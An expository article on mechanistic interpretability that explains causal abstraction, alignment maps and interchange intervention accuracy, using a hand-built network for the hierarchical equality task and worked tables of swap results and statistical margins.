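# Mechanistic evidence that neural networks implement causal models of a task

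## Neural networks and algorithms described as causal models

A neural network is a computer program built from many simple units, called neurons, whose settings come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Researchers can read every number inside a network, but if the network is sizable, they cannot tell from reading those numbers how it arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how networks do this. Researchers in the field often claim that a network implements some algorithm, meaning a series of steps that a person could follow. Correct answers alone do not support such a claim, because two systems can give the same answers but compute them differently. The evidence must also show that the network and the algorithm compute their answers in the same way.

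The hierarchical equality task, from psychology, is small enough to make the question manageable. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the task to David Premack, who introduced a version in 1983. Psychologists have since used it to test abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees pass, but pigeons and other primates have not shown success.

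Let each object be a single bit, 0 or 1, so that an input has four bits and there are 16 possible inputs. One system uses a two-step algorithm that checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The other looks up the answer in a stored table of 16 entries, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

| First pair | Second pair 00 | Second pair 01 | Second pair 10 | Second pair 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
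| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two systems agree on all 16 inputs, so their outputs alone cannot distinguish them. The answer is yes exactly when the input contains an even number of ones, so a third system could give the same answers by counting ones, without comparing any pairs.

### Variables, mechanisms and interventions

We need a common way to describe the two systems before we can say how they differ. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal version, in which every variable also has a fixed range of possible values. An input variable depends on no other variable, so its mechanism is a constant, and giving the model an input means overwriting that constant. As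 long as no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, running the model forward from its inputs produces exactly one value for each variable.

Written this way, the two-step algorithm has seven variables. Four are inputs, A1 to A4. With eq(x, y) equal to 1 when x and y are the same and 0 otherwise, the remaining mechanisms are:

B1 = eq(A1, A2)
B2 = eq(A3, A4)
C = eq(B1, B2)

On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and the output C is 0.

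An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever its mechanism would have given, and runs the rest as usual. Suppose one sets B2 to 1 on that same input. C becomes 1. The third and fourth bits still differ, and nothing upstream of B2 has moved; the intervention has simply cut B2 loose from them. (Geiger and colleagues also define looser operations, which put a new rule in place of the old mechanism, say AND instead of equality. Here a constant is enough.)

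The lookup table is also a causal model, with four inputs, sixteen stored entries, and an output whose mechanism selects the entry that matches the input. Intervening on the entry for (1, 1, 1, 0) changes the answer to only that input. In the two-step algorithm, setting B2 to 1 changes the answer to all eight inputs whose second pair differs, which intervening on a single stored entry cannot do. Interventions on their internal variables can therefore distinguish the two systems, even though both give the same answer to every input.

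Ordinary programs easily fit the definition. A programmer intervenes on a program by pausing it, changing the value of a variable and letting it continue. For a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the variables are the tape cells at each moment, and an intervention fixes a cell to some symbol and prevents it from being rewritten. Geiger and colleagues write bubble sort, a simple method for sorting a list, as a causal model with infinitely many variables, so that it covers lists of any length.

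### A network as a causal model

A neural network can also be described as a causal model, with each neuron as a variable. In the simplest networks, a neuron's mechanism multiplies each number from the neurons before it by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of a layer form a vector, or list of numbers.

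A network small enough to check by hand, adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, solves hierarchical equality on bits. Its first layer has four neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

If the first pair matches, h1 and h2 are both 0; if it differs, one of them is 1. Call their sum p, and call the sum of h3 and h4 q. Thus p is 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a differing one, and q does the same for the second pair. A second layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, and the output neuron combines these into

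y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of y = 0 means yes, and any output above 0 means no. If both pairs match, y is 0. If both pairs differ, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. If one pair matches and the other differs, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is no.

For the earlier input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first layer has activations (0, 0, 1, 0), and y is 0.01. If we set h3 to 0 and run the rest of the network, y drops to 0 and the answer changes to yes. Setting B2 to 1 in the algorithm had the same effect. A simpler model is a causal abstraction of a more detailed one when matching interventions on the two have matching effects, as they do for the two-step algorithm and this small network.

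Nobody designs practical networks this way. Their weights come from gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction reduces the error on the training examples. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues also consider a network trained on the task, and remark that its weights provide no insight into whether it implements the two-step algorithm. Sometimes a network's design gives a strong hint. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), one network uses the same set of weights three times, once for each pair and once to compare the results, so the steps are built into its architecture. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) uses a plain three-layer network whose input objects are random vectors instead of bits. No part of its architecture is set aside for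 "the second pair matches", so the idea that some part plays this role is a hypothesis that needs to be tested.

Language models are causal models in the same sense, with vastly more variables. A language model takes a text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. It is usually a transformer, which keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads in each layer carry information from one token's vector to another's. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the stream to a memory that the heads read from and write to. After the last layer, only the vector at the final token determines the probabilities for the next one (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026). A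 location in a transformer is therefore a layer and a token position, and a researcher can record or overwrite the vector at any location.

### What behaviour and probes leave open

One can try every input when there are only four bits, but a test on random vectors or English sentences covers only a sample, so the system may fail on untried inputs. Even flawless answers would be compatible with several methods. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) considers three algorithms for hierarchical equality. The first is the two-step algorithm, the second works out whether the first pair matches and then does everything else in a single step, and the third copies the first object and computes the answer from there. All three are always right and differ only in their intermediate values.

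The Stanford AI Lab's overview of this line of work describes networks that have perfect accuracy but depart from the intended causal model when researchers intervene on their internal states. Millière and Buckner discuss a case from psychology in which GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether a reader can track another person's false belief. It did much worse when a different researcher made small changes to the stories. They add that it is also unsafe to infer from a wrong answer that the ability is missing, just as a slip of the tongue does not prove ignorance of grammar.

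One way to look inside a network without intervening on its activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. The researcher runs the network on many inputs, stores the activations at some location, labels each with the property of interest (for example, "second pair matches"), fits the classifier, and tests it on activations it has not seen. High accuracy means that the property can be decoded from the activations at that location.

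A property that a probe can decode may be present in the network's representations only in a weak sense. A powerful probe could compute the property from a plain copy of the input, or memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) recounts that researchers introduced control tasks for this reason. They train the same probe on random labels, and distrust it if it learns those nearly as well.

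Control tasks don't address the deeper problem that a network can encode information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden neurons compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the second neuron affects the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden activations are 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Probes recover i + j perfectly from the first neuron and k from the third. The network doesn't add i and j and then add k, as these probe results might suggest, because setting the first neuron to 100 leaves the output at 6.

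That network was designed to illustrate a point, but Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found the same mismatch in a trained vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The model counts black shapes with 100% accuracy. In its final layers, a probe on a patch containing a shape predicted the total count correctly more than 90% of the time, yet replacing that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly, but copying the activations of one square from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square looked the same in both images.

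Huang and Chang studied only one trained network and 20 pairs of images. Their probes were linear, so the poor readings in the middle layers show only that the count was not linearly readable there, not that it was absent. The late-layer result is also uncertain, because by then the background patches also carried the count, and copies elsewhere might have made up for the patch that Huang and Chang replaced. Still, the probe's accuracy did not reveal any of this, and finding out required an intervention.

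### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop the mathematics of causal models, has a general account of why more probing would not help. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels, and his note *3 layer causal hierarchy* gives everyday examples. Association questions are about what goes with what, such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. Intervention questions are about what happens if someone acts, such as whether taking aspirin will cure a headache. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened otherwise in a particular case, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer those about interventions and associations. But according to a theorem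 in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), data from one level almost always leave the answers at higher levels undetermined.

A probe shows only association, since it records which activations go with which property. Behavioural tests intervene, but only on the input variables, so they don't show what happens between input and output. Setting an activation intervenes on the network's internal variables. Researchers can also test a counterfactual directly by rerunning the network on the same input with one activation changed, whereas they can't rerun a person's headache without the aspirin that person took.

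In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level states what problem the system solves and why, the algorithmic level states which representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry them out. The two-step algorithm and the lookup table are rival accounts at the algorithmic level. The theory of causal models later provided a precise way to relate an algorithm to the system that implements it. In 2017 Paul Rubenstein and colleagues defined when two causal models with different variables give consistent accounts of one system, and in 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern worked out the case in which each variable of the simpler model stands for a cluster of variables in the detailed one. In 2020 Atticus Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Christopher Potts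 tested a language network by exchanging its activations between inputs, an operation now known as an interchange intervention. A year later, Geiger and colleagues combined that experiment with the theory. In their method, researchers write the hypothesis as a causal model, search the network for parts that might correspond to its variables, and intervene on both to see whether the effects agree.

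## When a causal model is an abstraction of a network

Comparing an intervention on a network with an intervention on an algorithm requires a translation between the two. A network's state is a list of numbers, one per neuron, whereas the two-step algorithm's state is a short list of values, such as B1 = 1 for "the first pair matches". To set B1 to 0 inside a network, a researcher must first decide which neurons stand for B1 and which of their activations count as 0. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make these decisions part of the hypothesis and state the exact conditions under which it is true.

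### The central condition

Call the network L, for low-level model, and the algorithm H, for high-level model. Two functions translate from one to the other. The function τ (tau) takes a complete state of the network, with a value for every neuron, to a complete state of the algorithm. The function ω (omega) takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

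τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. Here L_i is the network with the intervention i in place, and Run(L_i) is the state that results from running it. On the right, H_ω(i) is the algorithm with the translated intervention in place, and Run again gives the resulting state.

There are two ways to reach a state of the algorithm. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm and run that. Both must give the same value for every variable in the algorithm, not just the output. Giving a model an input also counts as an intervention, so the network must also match the algorithm's output when it runs without any intervention on its internals.

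Rubenstein and colleagues' original definition requires only that some suitable ω exist, while Geiger and colleagues specify a particular τ and ω, a difference they consider inessential. Both functions may leave some network states and interventions untranslated, but every state of the algorithm and every intervention on it must have at least one counterpart in the network. If one intervention does everything another does and more, the same must be true of their translations under ω.

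### Groups of neurons

Exact transformation alone is a loose requirement, because τ may mix all the neurons together. People who claim that a network contains an algorithm usually mean that different groups of neurons stand for different variables. Constructive abstraction makes this a requirement. Each high-level variable must have a non-empty group of neurons that doesn't overlap with any other group, and a map π (pi) from the group's activations to a value of the variable. Some neurons may belong to no group.

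The groups and their maps form the alignment map, which determines τ and ω. To translate a state, τ applies each π to its own group. To translate an intervention, ω does the same with the activations that the intervention sets, provided that it sets whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if these τ and ω satisfy the central condition.

An intervention on only part of a group does not translate into an intervention on the causal model. In the earlier example, setting h3 alone to 0 had the same effect as setting B2 to 1, but only because h4 was already 0, so the pair became (0, 0).

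### The small network in full

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality has 13 neurons: four inputs, two hidden layers of four, and an output. The neurons of the second hidden layer, k1 to k4, have activations ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q, where p = h1 + h2 and q = h3 + h4 as before. The output neuron weights them by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99.

The first version of *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, where Geiger and colleagues present this network, prints the last two weights as +0.99. The plus sign must be wrong, because it makes y equal to 1.98 when both pairs differ, which means no, and the correct answer is yes. The general formula in *Causal Abstraction* has minus signs. A weight of exactly −1 would not work either, because y would then be 0 for every input. With −0.99, y is nonzero when exactly one pair differs.

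The alignment map is as follows.

| High-level variable | Neurons | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | x1, x2, x3, x4 | The same value, 0 or 1 |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
| None | k1, k2, k3, k4 | |

Take the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Both pairs match, all eight hidden activations are 0, and y is 0, so the answer is yes. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1) the first pair differs, and (h1, h2) is (1, 0). Now run the network on (0, 0, 1, 1) again, but with (h1, h2) set to (1, 0). The second hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0), and

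y = ReLU(1 + 0 − 0.99 − 0) = 0.01,

so the answer changes to no. Translating this state gives the inputs (0, 0, 1, 1), B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0. For the other route, ω translates the intervention as "set B1 to 0". The algorithm then computes B2 = 1 from the last two bits and C = eq(0, 1) = 0. The two routes agree on all seven variables.

Checking every case takes little more work. For any input, (h1, h2) and (h3, h4) are each (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1). For each of the 16 inputs, one can leave each pair alone or set it to one of these three values, which makes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 runs. The second hidden layer depends only on p and q, which are each 0 or 1, so checking the four combinations of p and q covers all 256 runs.

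| p, q | k1, k2, k3, k4 | Sum before the last ReLU | y | B1, B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | −1.98 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |

In every row, y is 0 exactly when C is 1. Setting y directly also gives a match automatically, because nothing comes after y. The two-step algorithm is therefore a constructive abstraction of this network.

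Geiger and colleagues build a larger network of the same kind by hand. Its objects are a triangle, a square and a pentagon, each coded as a pair of arbitrary numbers, and it has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs. Replacing the activations for one intermediate variable with those from another input gives 81² = 6,561 cases. Replacing the activations for both variables, each from a separately chosen input, gives 81³ = 531,441. Their published code checks that the condition holds.

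### Activations that no input produces

All these runs used activations that the network produces on some input. But a researcher can set a neuron to any number, and for some values the network and the algorithm give different answers. Suppose a researcher sets h1 and h2 both to 1, which no input does, while the second pair matches. Because h1 and h2 are equal, the map gives B1 = 1, and the algorithm outputs yes. But p is now 2, so y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network outputs no.

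Changing the map would fix this case but not others, such as setting h1 to 200 and h2 to 0. If the second pair then matches, y is 2 and the answer is no, which would require B1 to be 0. If the second pair differs, y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the answer is still no, but this would require B1 to be 1, so no single value of B1 fits both results.

So it matters that π may be partial. Beckers and Halpern's original definition of constructive abstraction required each map to cover every possible value of its group, but Geiger and colleagues drop that requirement. When they test a network by swapping activations between inputs, they define the map for an internal group only on activations that some input produces, and map each one to the value the algorithm's variable has on that input.

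We can sometimes detect a bad choice of group at this stage, before any intervention. Suppose someone proposes h1 alone as the group for B1. The value of h1 is 0 for both (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), but the first pair matches only in (0, 0, 1, 1). No map from h1 can therefore give B1 the right value on both inputs.

When the maps are partial, the claim that a network implements an algorithm covers only some of the possible interventions on the network. It still covers more than the network's normal runs, because a permitted intervention can combine activations that never occur together in those runs. In the worked example, the input bits (0, 0) and the hidden activations (1, 0) never occur in the same normal run.

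### What an abstraction leaves out

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment map breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation drops some variables and links their neighbours directly. Variable merge turns each group of variables into a single variable, and value merge treats several values of a variable as one.

Applying these operations in turn reduces the hand-built network to the two-step algorithm. Dropping k1 to k4 makes y depend directly on the first hidden layer. Merging h1 with h2, and h3 with h4, leaves two intermediate variables whose values are pairs of numbers. The last step replaces the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with 0 and the pair (0, 0) with 1. It also replaces an output of 0.01 with 0 and an output of 0 with 1.

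The last step discards information. A value of (1, 0) means the first bit was larger, and (0, 1) means the second was, but the algorithm has no variable for this. In the network for shapes, the activations for a differing pair add up to about 1.30 for a pentagon and a triangle, 1.58 for a pentagon and a square, and 1.62 for a square and a triangle, but all three count as "different".

Discarding such differences can make an explanation better. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. The better explanation is that the target was red. Similarly, "the first pair differs" explains the network's answer better than "h1 is 1 and h2 is 0", because swapping those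 two activations would not change the answer.

An abstraction can also simplify the links between variables. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that adds three numbers x, y and z, and an algorithm that computes x + y and then adds z. If each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer, the neurons that represent x + y may depend on z and even correlate with it. The algorithm has no link from z to x + y, but it can still be an abstraction of the network as long as z never changes which value of x + y those neurons represent.

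One system can have correct abstractions at many levels of detail. Geiger and colleagues start from their causal model of bubble sort and remove the individual comparisons, which gives a model of the list after each pass. They then merge the passes and keep only each position's final value, so the resulting model turns an unsorted list directly into a sorted one.

Abstraction taken that far keeps only the input-output behaviour. A model of hierarchical equality with only the four inputs and C, linked by a single rule, is a constructive abstraction of the hand-built network, and also of the lookup table and any other system that gets all 16 answers right. A hypothesis about how a network solves the task therefore needs variables between the input and the output.

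### What an abstraction has to keep

Those intermediate variables must preserve the effects of interventions, which is a stronger requirement than carrying the right information. The neuron k3 equals p, so a probe could read B1 from it without error. Suppose k3 alone is the group for B1. On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), setting k3 to 1 makes the sum before the last ReLU −0.99, so y stays at 0 and the answer stays yes. Setting B1 to 0 in the algorithm changes the answer to no. The network and the algorithm disagree because k1 and k2 also depend on the first pair, and the intervention on k3 doesn't change them. Flipping k3 between 0 and 1 in each of the four rows of the table above gives the algorithm's answer only in the row where p is 0 and q is 1.

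Constructive abstraction also distinguishes the small network from the lookup table. Each of the table's 21 variables would need its own group of neurons, but the network has only 13, so the table can't be a constructive abstraction of the network. The two-step algorithm isn't a constructive abstraction of the table either, because B1 would have to correspond to some of the stored entries, which don't change with the input as B1 does.

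### Degrees of fit

A single mismatch among half a million interventions is enough to violate the central condition. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, which measures how close the condition comes to holding. The measure depends on the score used for the difference between the two states that should be equal, the probability assigned to each intervention, and the method of combining the scores, such as averaging.

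In one of their examples, the low-level model adds whole numbers, and the translation keeps only the last digit of each number. The high-level model adds the two last digits. Its result is correct when they add up to less than 10, and 10 too high for the other 45 of the 100 possible pairs, so the average error is 4.5.

The network with the mistaken plus signs shows how much the score depends on the choice of test. Its answer differs from the two-step algorithm's only when both hidden groups register a difference. If a test uses all 16 inputs equally often and doesn't intervene on the network's internals, the two agree 75% of the time, but they always agree if it excludes the inputs on which both pairs differ. Beckers and colleagues proposed measuring the largest error instead of the average, so that many successes don't dilute a rare failure. Geiger and colleagues don't recommend one measure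 for all purposes, and suggest that safety may require a perfect fit on some kinds of input and not on others.

The plus-sign network also matches another algorithm exactly. Its output is 0 only when both pairs match, so replacing C = eq(B1, B2) with C = B1 AND B2 gives a constructive abstraction of it. Choosing an algorithm is harder for a network that follows the two-step algorithm except on one input, where the neurons for the second pair wrongly indicate a match. Strictly speaking, this network implements a version of the algorithm with the exception written into B2's mechanism. But Geiger and colleagues point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the version without the exception may explain more. It is simpler, it may predict new behaviour better, and the larger system may treat the odd answer as an error to correct. It also makes sense of the idea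 that the neurons misrepresent the second pair, because their value would be correct if the exception were part of the algorithm.

### No computation without abstraction

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. Early answers, including one Hilary Putnam gave in 1967, required only a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. After a series of objections, many philosophers concluded that this is too easy to satisfy. In the 1990s David Chalmers proposed a stricter test, which requires the system to divide into parts whose causal relations mirror the computation's structure.

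Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to make that idea precise. Under their principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements a computation only if the computation, written as a causal model, is a constructive abstraction of the system or of some translation of it. A translation describes the system's state in new variables without losing information, for example by rotating a layer's activations. The principle allows translations because trained networks tend to spread a variable across many neurons.

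They first offer the principle as a necessary condition only, partly because it concerns causal structure and doesn't cover meaning. Its name echoes Jerry Fodor's slogan "no computation without representation", and some philosophers hold that a system implements a computation only if its internal states also represent the right things. On an account that Geiger and colleagues adopt, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can be wrong. The hidden pair (h1, h2) meets all three requirements if we assume that the inputs and the output already have meanings. It tracks whether the first two bits match, the output depends on it, and it can be wrong, as in the worked example, where it stood for "different" while both bits were 0. But someone who thinks representation takes more than a causal role will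 want a further condition.

The other reason is that the principle allows any translation that loses no information, however complicated. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes the answer to hierarchical equality in one step from all four bits. It also checks whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the result. Combining that unused result with the final answer yields a variable that equals 1 exactly when the second pair matches, and rewriting the circuit with this variable gives the two-step algorithm. The principle therefore doesn't rule out that the circuit implements the two-step algorithm, even though the circuit never compares the second pair on its own. Geiger and colleagues lean towards accepting that the principle is sufficient as well as necessary, but they admit that many people would be reluctant to say this circuit implements the algorithm.

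## Interchange interventions and what they can establish

The small network for hierarchical equality has so few permitted states that a person can check them all. A trained network has far too many, so researchers test a sample of interventions on it. Most often they use interchange interventions, which take the value an internal variable has on one input and substitute it during a run on another input. The share of these tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced this measure.

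### The procedure

1. Write the hypothesis as a causal model with at least one variable between input and output, such as B1 ("the first pair matches") in the two-step algorithm.
2. Choose the neurons that supposedly stand for that variable, here h1 and h2.
3. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the chosen neurons.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite the chosen neurons with the recorded activations. Let everything after them compute as usual, and note the output.
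5. Do the same to the algorithm. Find B1's value on the source, then run the algorithm on the base with B1 set to that value.
6. Compare the two outputs, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

In this example, the base is (1, 1, 1, 0) and the source is (0, 1, 0, 0). Each has one matching pair and one differing pair, so the correct answer to both is no. On the source, B1 is 0. When that value replaces B1 in the algorithm's run on the base, both pairs count as different and the output becomes yes. In the network, h1 and h2 are 0 and 1 on the source. When those activations replace the ones in the base run, p and q are both 1, y is 0, and the answer is also yes. Since the answer to both original inputs is no, a network that repeated its answer to either one would fail the test.

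Geiger and colleagues also illustrate interchange interventions with an algorithm that adds x and y, then adds z to the result. Their base input is (1, 2, 3), which sums to 6, and their source input is (4, 5, 6), which sums to 15. If the chosen neurons hold x + y, copying their values from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

Over many pairs, with b for the base, s for the source and N for the chosen neurons,

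Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the fraction of tested input pairs (b, s) for which L, run on b with N taken from s, gives the same output as H, run on b with B1 taken from s.

When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the comparison simply tests whether the network gets that input right. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a special case of IIA.

### Why the values come from real inputs

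When the activations come from a source run, the researcher doesn't need to work out that (0, 1) means "different" in the hidden layer, because the algorithm provides their meaning. The alignment map doesn't cover arbitrary activations, such as an h1 of 200, so the algorithm would have no corresponding value to compare them with.

The usual alternative is ablation, which tries to remove a part of the network by overwriting it with zeros, its average activation, or noise. The result is hard to interpret, as the hand-built network shows. Setting h1 and h2 to zero inserts the code for a match instead of removing the information about the first pair, so the network answers as if that pair always matched. Each unit averages 0.25 over the 16 inputs, so setting both to their averages makes p equal to 0.5. If the second pair matches, y is then 0.5 − 0.495 = 0.005 and the answer is no. If it differs,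 y is 0 and the answer is yes. The network now answers as if the first pair always differed, which on every input is the opposite of its answer with zeros.

Even when it uses values taken from real runs, a swap can create a combination of activations that never occurs in a normal run, and the network may then give the right answer by a route it doesn't normally take.

### Reading a score

The hand-built network has 16 inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ordered pairs of base and source. Swapping h1 and h2 together gives an IIA of 100%, because the swap transfers all of p from the source to the base, and the rest of the network depends on the first pair only through p.

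Suppose a researcher had picked h1 alone, which misses the pair (0, 1). The table sorts the 256 cases by the first pair of each input. The second pair doesn't affect whether the two outputs agree.

| Source's first pair | Base's first pair | B1 after the swap | h1 and h2 after the swap | Cases | Same output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 1 | 0, 0 | 64 | Yes |
| Matches | 10 | 1 | 0, 0 | 32 | Yes |
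| Matches | 01 | 1 | 0, 1 | 32 | No |
| 10 | Matches | 0 | 1, 0 | 32 | Yes |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 1, 0 | 16 | Yes |
| 10 | 01 | 0 | 1, 1 | 16 | Yes |
| 01 | Matches | 0 | 0, 0 | 32 | No |
| 01 | 10 | 0 | 0, 0 | 16 | No |
| 01 | 01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 16 | Yes |

The outputs agree in 176 cases, or 68.75%. Sixteen of these agreements, in the row with (1, 1), are partly luck. No input produces that state, and p is 2 instead of 1, but the output neuron happens to respond the same way to both values.

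A score of 68.75% is only 18.75 percentage points above the 50% the network would score with no swap. In that case, the network gives its normal answer to the base, which matches the algorithm's swapped answer whenever the first pairs of base and source have the same status. This is true of 128 cases, half the total.

It helps to separate the cases in which the swap should change the algorithm's answer from those in which it shouldn't.

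| Neurons swapped | All 256 cases | 128 cases where the answer should change | 128 cases where it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| h1 alone | 68.75% | 50% | 87.5% |
| None | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| h3 and h4 (the wrong pair) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the answer should change, h1 does no better than neurons that belong to the other pair of objects. Most of its apparent success comes from cases in which the network would have given the right answer without the intervention.

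The baseline isn't always 50%. For adding three digits as above, doing nothing agrees with the algorithm only if x + y is the same in both inputs, which happens in 6.7% of cases. For hierarchical equality on a sample where the first pair matches nine times out of ten, doing nothing scores 82%. Geiger, Wu and colleagues give an example of a tiny network that computes AND, which is true only if both inputs are true. The network is right on all four inputs, and its IIA is 81.25%, or 26 of 32 swaps. But AND is usually false even after a swap, so doing nothing scores 24 of 32, or 75%. An IIA of 81% on one task and 60% on another therefore doesn't show that the first network fits its algorithm better.

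### From a high score to an algorithm

To get from a high IIA to the conclusion that a network implements an algorithm, a researcher needs something like the following argument.

1. The network and the algorithm agree on nearly all the interchange interventions tested.
2. These tests covered the variables that set the algorithm apart from its rivals.
3. There were enough of them for the score to be close to the one that all possible pairs would give.
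4. The inputs were representative of those that the claim is about.
5. The score is well above what doing nothing, or swapping unrelated neurons, would give.
6. So on inputs of this kind, the chosen neurons play (nearly enough) the parts that the algorithm assigns to its variables.

The second premise is easy to overlook. The 100% for h1 and h2 tested only B1, so it fits the two-step algorithm and the one that checks the first pair and then does the rest in a single step equally well. To distinguish them, one also has to swap h3 and h4 for B2, and ideally swap both groups at once from two different sources, which takes 16³ = 4,096 runs for this network. Even then, IIA compares only outputs, whereas the definition of abstraction requires every variable of the algorithm to have the right value.

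As for the fourth premise, swaps can test combinations that no input in the sample contains. The network with the mistaken plus signs makes no errors on a sample that excludes inputs where both pairs differ, but a swap can combine a differing first pair from the source with a differing second pair in the base. Of the 144 base-source pairs from the remaining 12 inputs, 16 do this, and the IIA drops to 88.9%. If the sample had contained no input whose second pair differs, swapping the first pair would not have revealed the fault.

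A low score refutes the specific claim that the chosen neurons play the causal role of the variable on the tested inputs. It doesn't show whether the algorithm or the choice of neurons is wrong. The 68.75% for h1, for example, would be a poor reason to reject the two-step algorithm, since adding h2 brings the score to 100%. The variable may also be spread across so many neurons that no set of whole neurons isolates it.

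### How many pairs are enough

The third premise is statistical. Papers in the field typically report one percentage from a few thousand swaps, with no margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) supplies the margins. It treats IIA as the average of a yes-or-no result over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, and estimates that average from a random sample.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance and draws them independently, the true score lies, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

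√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the measured one. At 95% confidence, 1,000 tests give a margin of 4.3 percentage points either way, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400 tests.

This formula no longer holds if the researcher looks at the results along the way and stops when they are good. Asiaee also gives margins that stay valid however often the researcher looks. At 5,000 tests, the simplest version has a margin of 4.6 points, compared with 1.9 when the number of tests is fixed beforehand. A better version is based on an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true score, starting with one unit of money each time. If a value is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, so a value can be discarded once betting against it has produced that much. This method needs few tests when results vary little. For one simplified network, it took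 64 tests to establish a score of at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

That network came from an experiment on handwritten digits. Asiaee took a network with more than 98% accuracy and made twelve simplified versions, which keep between 64 and 256 of the 512 neurons in its second hidden layer. He then swapped activations in the original and in each simplified version, including each retained neuron with a fixed probability, and compared their predictions. With a probability of 0.1, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a probability of 0.5, the same version agreed 69% of the time, and none of the twelve could be shown to reach 90%. The 30-point gap is too large to be sampling error. The two figures measure agreement under mild and severe disturbance, so a paper's claim is incomplete if it doesn't state which it used.

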